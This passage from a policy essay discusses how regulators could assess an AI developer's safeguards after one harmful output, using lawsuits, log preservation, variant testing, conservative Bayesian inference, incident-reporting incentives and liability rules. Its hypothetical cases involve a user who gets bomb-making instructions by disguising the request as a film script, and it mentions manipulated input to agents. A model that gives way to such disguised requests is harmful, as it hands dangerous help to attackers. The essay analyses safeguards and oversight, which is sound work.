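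A month after the suit, Bonta told Bloomberg he was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive and by the company's actions since, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Other officials later went to court over similar harms. Florida sued in June 2026, and its attorney general said OpenAI had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", as SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports. At least eight states have alleged that ChatGPT had harmed children and given adults dangerous medical advice, among other things. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

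British Columbia's suit against OpenAI also concerns one user, who carried out a mass school shooting. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. OpenAI says it detected the activity and banned the account months earlier, but that the activity did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Because OpenAI had already found this user, the rarity of such users is not much of a defence. The court would have to judge whether the threshold was too high, which depends partly on how many harmless people OpenAI would have reported under a lower one.

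### Isolated failure or known risk?

In these cases, plaintiffs try to show that a failure was part of a pattern or came from a risk the developer already knew about. Developers answer that the failure was unusual, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that their competitors have the same problem. Some campaigners want AI development to stop altogether because of the risk. On 12 November, a coalition sued five leading AI companies to halt it, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

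A long list of incidents can result from scale alone, even if it looks like a pattern. The adequate system in the running example produces one severe output a day, so someone with full access to its logs could list 80 in less than three months. The list is much stronger evidence that the safeguards were inadequate if the incidents had the same cause and the developer knew of the early ones before the later ones happened. For the same reason, AliExpress's delays in removing products it already knew were illegal were persuasive evidence.

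A developer's claim that failures are rare is likewise only as reliable as its search for them. To support the claim, it would need to disclose how many requests or test runs it searched, how it searched them and everything it found. Usually only the developer has those records. If OpenAI wants to argue that 80 incidents is a small number, it will have to disclose how many requests or test runs they were drawn from.

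## How could a regulator decide after a single failure?

In a service with billions of requests, one severe output is weak evidence of poor safeguards. But it points a regulator to places where much better evidence may exist. The regulator could take these steps:

1. Define the class of harm and the highest failure rate it will tolerate.
2. Have the developer preserve its records and the exact version of the system.
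3. Find out how the failure happened.
4. Find out what the developer knew beforehand.
5. Test the preserved system on similar requests.
6. Check whether the relevant controls were running.
7. Run the same tests on competitors' systems.
8. Judge how the developer responded.
9. Choose a measure that fits the findings.

### Set the limit first

The regulator should set the tolerable failure rate before it studies the failure, or hindsight will influence the figure. It can work backwards from the harm. Suppose one in 1,000 usable sets of bomb-making instructions leads to an attack. A model that fails once in a billion requests, and answers a billion a day, would then contribute to an attack about every three years. If the legislature will accept only one attack in a century, the model can produce at most ten such outputs a year:

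tolerable failure rate = 10 / 365 billion ≈ 1 in 36 billion

The figure of one in 1,000 would be mostly guesswork, and the limit depends directly on it. Still, once the regulator publishes the guess, others can challenge it.

A limit on total harm is stricter for large developers, because a company with ten times the traffic must fail a tenth as often per request. That seems right for harms to outsiders, who don't care how many other requests the model answered safely. But it could push users towards small developers with worse safeguards. For simplicity, suppose this regulator accepts one failure in 10⁹ requests, the adequate system's rate in the running example.

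### Preserve the system before fixing it

The developer should fix a dangerous gap at once, but the fix can destroy the evidence. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 73*) requires a provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and might affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer can protect both its users and the evidence by copying the system before fixing the live version.

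The developer could also give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the copied files, which would expose any later change.

A regulator will struggle to recover logs that the developer never kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete activity logs for a default period, and longer if an incident needs more investigation. These logs cover the agent's prompts, the web pages and other material it took in, its reasoning and its actions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated input may exist only briefly, before or during the agent's run, so an order to preserve it could easily come too late.

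Keeping more logs also reduces privacy. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. Keeping logs for a short period by default, and for longer when the filters flag a conversation, seems a reasonable compromise.

### How it happened and what the developer knew

Investigators should first repeat the exact request many times on the preserved copy, because a model's output is partly random. If the model fails in 300 of 1,000 runs, the safeguards have a real gap. If it never fails again, the original output was improbable even for that request. Investigators can then change one thing at a time to find which control mattered, for example by turning on a filter that was off and checking whether the failures stop.

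The regulator also needs to establish whether the developer knew of the weakness or should have known. The best evidence is documents written before the failure, such as risk assessments, testers' reports and records of decisions about which problems to leave for later. To limit hindsight bias, the regulator could remove any mention of the failure from these documents and give them to outside experts, mixed in with documents from developers that had no such failure. The experts would then say which safeguards they would have approved.

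In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes that courts let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide, without further evidence about the developer's precautions. One reason is that injured people may struggle to find independent experts, since many experts have worked at the leading labs, own shares in them or have friends there. This is a good argument for giving injured people a hearing, but a regulator has less need to rely on the inference because it can order tests.

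### Test similar requests

Suppose an adequate system fails on 1 in 10,000 variants of the request that caused the failure, and an inadequate one fails on 1 in 100. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous in this way, these rates match the running example's one in 10⁹ and one in 10⁷ requests. Testers try 1,000 variants and none gets through. The likelihood ratio in favour of adequacy is

0.9999^1000 / 0.99^1000 ≈ 21,000

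The regulator would need about 100 million clean outputs to get the same ratio from requests drawn at random from all traffic. Testing near the failure is much more informative because the two systems' chances of failing differ by about 1 in 100 on each variant, but by only about 1 in 10 million on each random request.

One failure in the 1,000 variants still favours adequacy by about 200 to 1. Two failures barely favour either conclusion, and three favour inadequacy by about 50 to 1.

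A clean test is much weaker evidence if the developer may already have patched that case. If there is a 10% chance that the testers unknowingly received a patched copy, which would pass whether or not the original safeguards were adequate, the ratio for a clean test falls from 21,000 to about 9. The fingerprint therefore matters more than testing another thousand variants. Tests of the patched system are still useful, but only as evidence about the fix.

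The regulator should choose the variants itself and keep them secret. They should differ in wording, language, disguise and length of conversation.

Choosing the benchmark is harder because even an adequate system has weak spots, and a failure is likely to lead investigators to one. Such a system may be very safe overall and still fail on far more than 1 in 10,000 variants of the request that caused the failure. Before using that figure as a benchmark, the regulator should measure how often systems it considers adequate fail on variants of requests they are known to have failed on. A clean result applies only to requests similar to the one that caused the failure.

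### Controls, competitors and the response

A test on a copy can't show that the developer had its filters running everywhere, so the regulator should also sample the logs from the weeks before the failure.

Competitors' systems help to show what was achievable. If one system fails on 14 of the 1,000 variants and a competitor's fails on none, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the two systems were equally good, 14 failures would all come from the first only about once in 16,000 times. The competitor evidently had a better defence against these requests, and the regulator can ask whether it was affordable and whether it blocked many harmless requests. If every system fails equally often, current methods may be unable to fix the weakness, or the whole industry may be careless.

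When judging the response, the regulator should look at how long the developer took to limit the damage, whether it fixed the underlying weakness or just the reported wording, and whether it searched its logs for earlier cases. The answers mainly affect how closely the regulator needs to supervise the developer afterwards.

### Combining the evidence

To combine evidence about process and outcomes, the regulator multiplies its starting odds that the safeguards were inadequate by the likelihood ratio for each. The ratio is below 1 for evidence that favours adequacy. The regulator must also count each fact only once. If engineers' messages and the logs both show that a filter was off, they count as one finding.

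This calculation needs a starting probability, and people will disagree about it. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this problem. The assessor states only the prior confidence they can justify, such as "90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10⁹", and then calculates the worst conclusion consistent with that statement.

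Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem of this kind. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, then sees n random outputs with no failures. For any limit p above ε, their confidence that the rate is at most p should be at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst case is a system that only just meets the goal and one that only just exceeds the limit, because these are the hardest to tell apart by testing.

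Here is how much testing the formula requires for 95% confidence in the running example. The middle column gives the amount needed to show that the overall failure rate is at most one in 10⁷, when the goal was one in 10⁹. The last column gives the amount needed to show that at most 1 in 100 variants fails, when the goal was 1 in 10,000.

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Clean random outputs | Clean variants |
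|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 million | 75 |
| 50% | 30 million | 300 |
| 10% | 52 million | 520 |

A good process audit can therefore reduce the amount of testing needed, while a poor one increases it. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles. The RAND calculation described earlier, which ignores prior knowledge, gives 275 million.

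A single failure in the random sample raises these figures sharply. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that blames a death on bad luck and asks to continue testing. Their formula raises the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. In the running example, it raises the 7.5 million outputs to about 123 million, assuming that no real system fails less than once in 10¹² requests. The increase is so large because, in the worst case, a system that meets the goal would almost never fail, so even one failure is strong evidence that the system doesn't meet it.

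Earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), found that it is more cautious to keep a failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start the count again, as a developer might prefer. In one example, where the prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, software must handle 4,602 requests without failure to give 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46. With one failure on record, the total rises to 9,229. Salako and Muhammad also show that a prior belief that the software might be perfect does not help after a failure. If the assessor has no other justified belief, the guaranteed reliability is zero, however many successes follow.

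Replacing the model raises a similar problem. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the necessary 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 99% sure the new version is no worse needs another 19 million clean miles. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

The method's result depends on the prior confidence, so somebody has to justify the 90% figure. The method also assumes that failures are independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from this assumption can matter a lot.

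### Which mistake is worse?

A regulator can wrongly condemn a developer with adequate safeguards or wrongly clear one with inadequate safeguards. It should act when the probability of inadequacy is above

cost of wrongly condemning / (cost of wrongly condemning + cost of wrongly clearing)

If wrongly clearing the developer and wrongly condemning it are equally bad, the threshold for condemning it is a 50% probability that its safeguards were inadequate. How bad each mistake is depends on what the regulator plans to do. For a temporary restriction on a dangerous feature, wrongly clearing the developer might be four times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 20%. For a large fine, wrongly condemning it might be four times as bad, which raises the threshold to 80%.

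The choice of measure also depends on whether the developer took reasonable care:

| | Developer took reasonable care | Developer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate probably tolerable | Record the failure and check the fix | Order better procedures, with a fine for serious neglect |
| Failure rate probably too high | Restrict the system until it improves | Restrict the system and fine the developer |

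### Two developers with the same failure

Two hypothetical developers, Ash and Birch, each answer a billion requests a day. Each developer's model gave bomb-making instructions to one user who disguised the request as part of a film script.

| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Both filters ran and missed an unusual disguise | One filter was off in long conversations to save money |
| Earlier warnings | None found, and testers had tried many disguises | A tester reported the gap four months before |
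| Failures in 1,000 variants | 0 | 14 |
| Filter logs | Filters ran in 60 of 60 sampled conversations | One filter did not run in 19 of 60 |
| Response | Fixed the weakness in six hours and searched its logs | Blocked only the reported wording, after nine days |

The regulator starts with a 10% probability that each developer's safeguards were inadequate, or odds of 1 to 9. It judges that Ash's process evidence is twice as likely if the safeguards were adequate, and that Birch's is five times as likely if they were inadequate. It also allows a 10% chance that each test was flawed, for example because it used a patched copy or unfair variants. This limits the likelihood ratio from Ash's test to about 9 in favour of adequacy, and the ratio from Birch's to about 10 in favour of inadequacy.

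The probability that the safeguards were inadequate falls to about 0.6% for Ash and rises to about 85% for Birch. The regulator clears Ash, which would be right even if wrongly clearing it were 100 times as bad as wrongly condemning it. Birch is above both thresholds, though only just above the one for a large fine. The case for a fine rests on both the failure rate and the gap Birch left open after a tester reported it.

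The ratios for the process evidence are judgements, and another regulator might choose different ones. If Birch's ratio were 2 instead of 5, the probability would be about 69%, enough for a restriction but not for the fine on the failure rate alone. Writing the figures down at least shows where the two regulators disagree.

### Would developers stop reporting failures?

If a report can lead to a fine, developers have a reason not to report. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability also discourages them from looking for risks, which is especially worrying because society relies on them to find those risks.

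Evidence from aviation suggests that people report fewer incidents when their reports can be made public or lead to prosecution. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation regulator to disclose the contents of its incident reports. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. In 2001 Denmark made reporting mandatory, promised confidentiality, and barred prosecutions based on the reports. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that reports of flight incidents then rose by more than 75%. Flight International reported that in the Netherlands, reports by air traffic controllers halved after the police prosecuted three controllers over an incident at Schiphol airport. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern elsewhere.

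These are before-and-after comparisons, and Denmark changed three things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from ending punishment. More reports also don't necessarily mean safer flying. Christensen's figures for private aircraft straying onto runways rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003 and fell to 9 by 2006. A safety campaign in 2002 may explain both the rise in reports and the later fall in incidents.

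Immunity can also prevent a regulator from punishing violations. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an American scheme that began in 1976. The space agency NASA received the reports and removed the names, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, waived punishment for everyone involved in a reported incident. The scheme brought in 16,000 reports in less than three years. But the FAA complained that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, a period in which the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases failed because the FAA had not checked for a report in time. A 1979 compromise limited immunity to the person who reported, and only if the FAA had not previously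 found that person in violation. The FAA could still record a violation.

The American scheme never covered accidents or crimes, and it mainly protected individuals such as pilots and controllers. An AI regulator could copy both features by protecting staff who report and by not using reports of near misses as evidence against the company. It could still act on evidence from other sources. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under the AI Act from liability and to set up independent investigators.

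For failures that do cause harm, the regulator can set penalties so that hiding a failure costs more on average than reporting it. If a reported failure has a 50% chance of leading to a fine and a hidden one has a 1% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding must be more than 50 times the fine for reporting. With a maximum penalty of 6% of turnover, the fine after an honest report would have to be below 0.12% of turnover. Better detection would allow larger fines.

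### Should good process earn protection?

Some proposals go further and protect developers from liability if their safety process meets a standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) summarises a bill under which a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) quotes experts who considered this a "very low" bar and thought the bill, which OpenAI supported, was unlikely to pass.

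A safe harbour like this rewards developers for their documents, and Birch could have published an excellent protocol and still ignored its tester's report. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar criticism of process duties in general, that developers will ask which boxes to check instead of how to make their systems safe.

A rebuttable presumption would be better than a full safe harbour against claims over users' misuse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prefers the safe harbour but offers the presumption as a weaker alternative. The law would presume in favour of a developer with a good audit, but evidence could overturn the presumption. Conservative Bayesian inference treats a good audit in much the same way. The audit reduces the number of clean tests a developer needs, but 14 failures in 1,000 variants would still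 count heavily against the developer.

### What if every developer is careless?

Comparing a developer with its competitors can excuse a weakness that they all share. In a 1932 American case, tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm, and Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that accepted professional practice is a defence only if it stands up to "logical scrutiny".

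The regulator should therefore use the comparison mainly as evidence against a developer. A competitor's better result is good evidence that a better defence was available. If competitors did equally badly, the regulator has reason to examine the whole industry, and perhaps to avoid fining one company for a problem nobody had solved. It could still restrict all the systems, because equally bad results do not raise the tolerable failure rate.

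### Strict liability for the worst harms

For some harms, people may reject any tolerable rate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault or common industry practice. Such harm includes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, and more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill adds up deaths over 12 months, so 100 separate deaths from rare failures in that period would meet the threshold, just as a single disaster that killed 100 people would.

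Strict liability helps here because the court doesn't have to estimate a failure rate or decide what a competent developer would have done. It also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. The Institute for Law & AI argues that strict liability simply makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

Ramakrishnan objects that under strict liability, developers would pay for the harms but receive only part of the benefits, so they would withhold useful capabilities. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities doesn't solve this, because it is hard to say which capabilities qualify. The model bill avoids some of that difficulty by defining the size of the harm instead, but developers would still have an incentive to withhold useful capabilities.

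Strict liability is also weakest for the largest harms. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, but would limit the amount and hold only the developer liable. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, though it leaves victims with less.

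Strict liability therefore seems better for deciding who pays than for deciding whether a system should stay in service. After a near miss there may be nobody to compensate, but the regulator still has to decide whether to restrict the system. If a legislature will tolerate no failures, no number of successful tests can satisfy it. It would have to ban the dangerous capability from public models or forbid their release.
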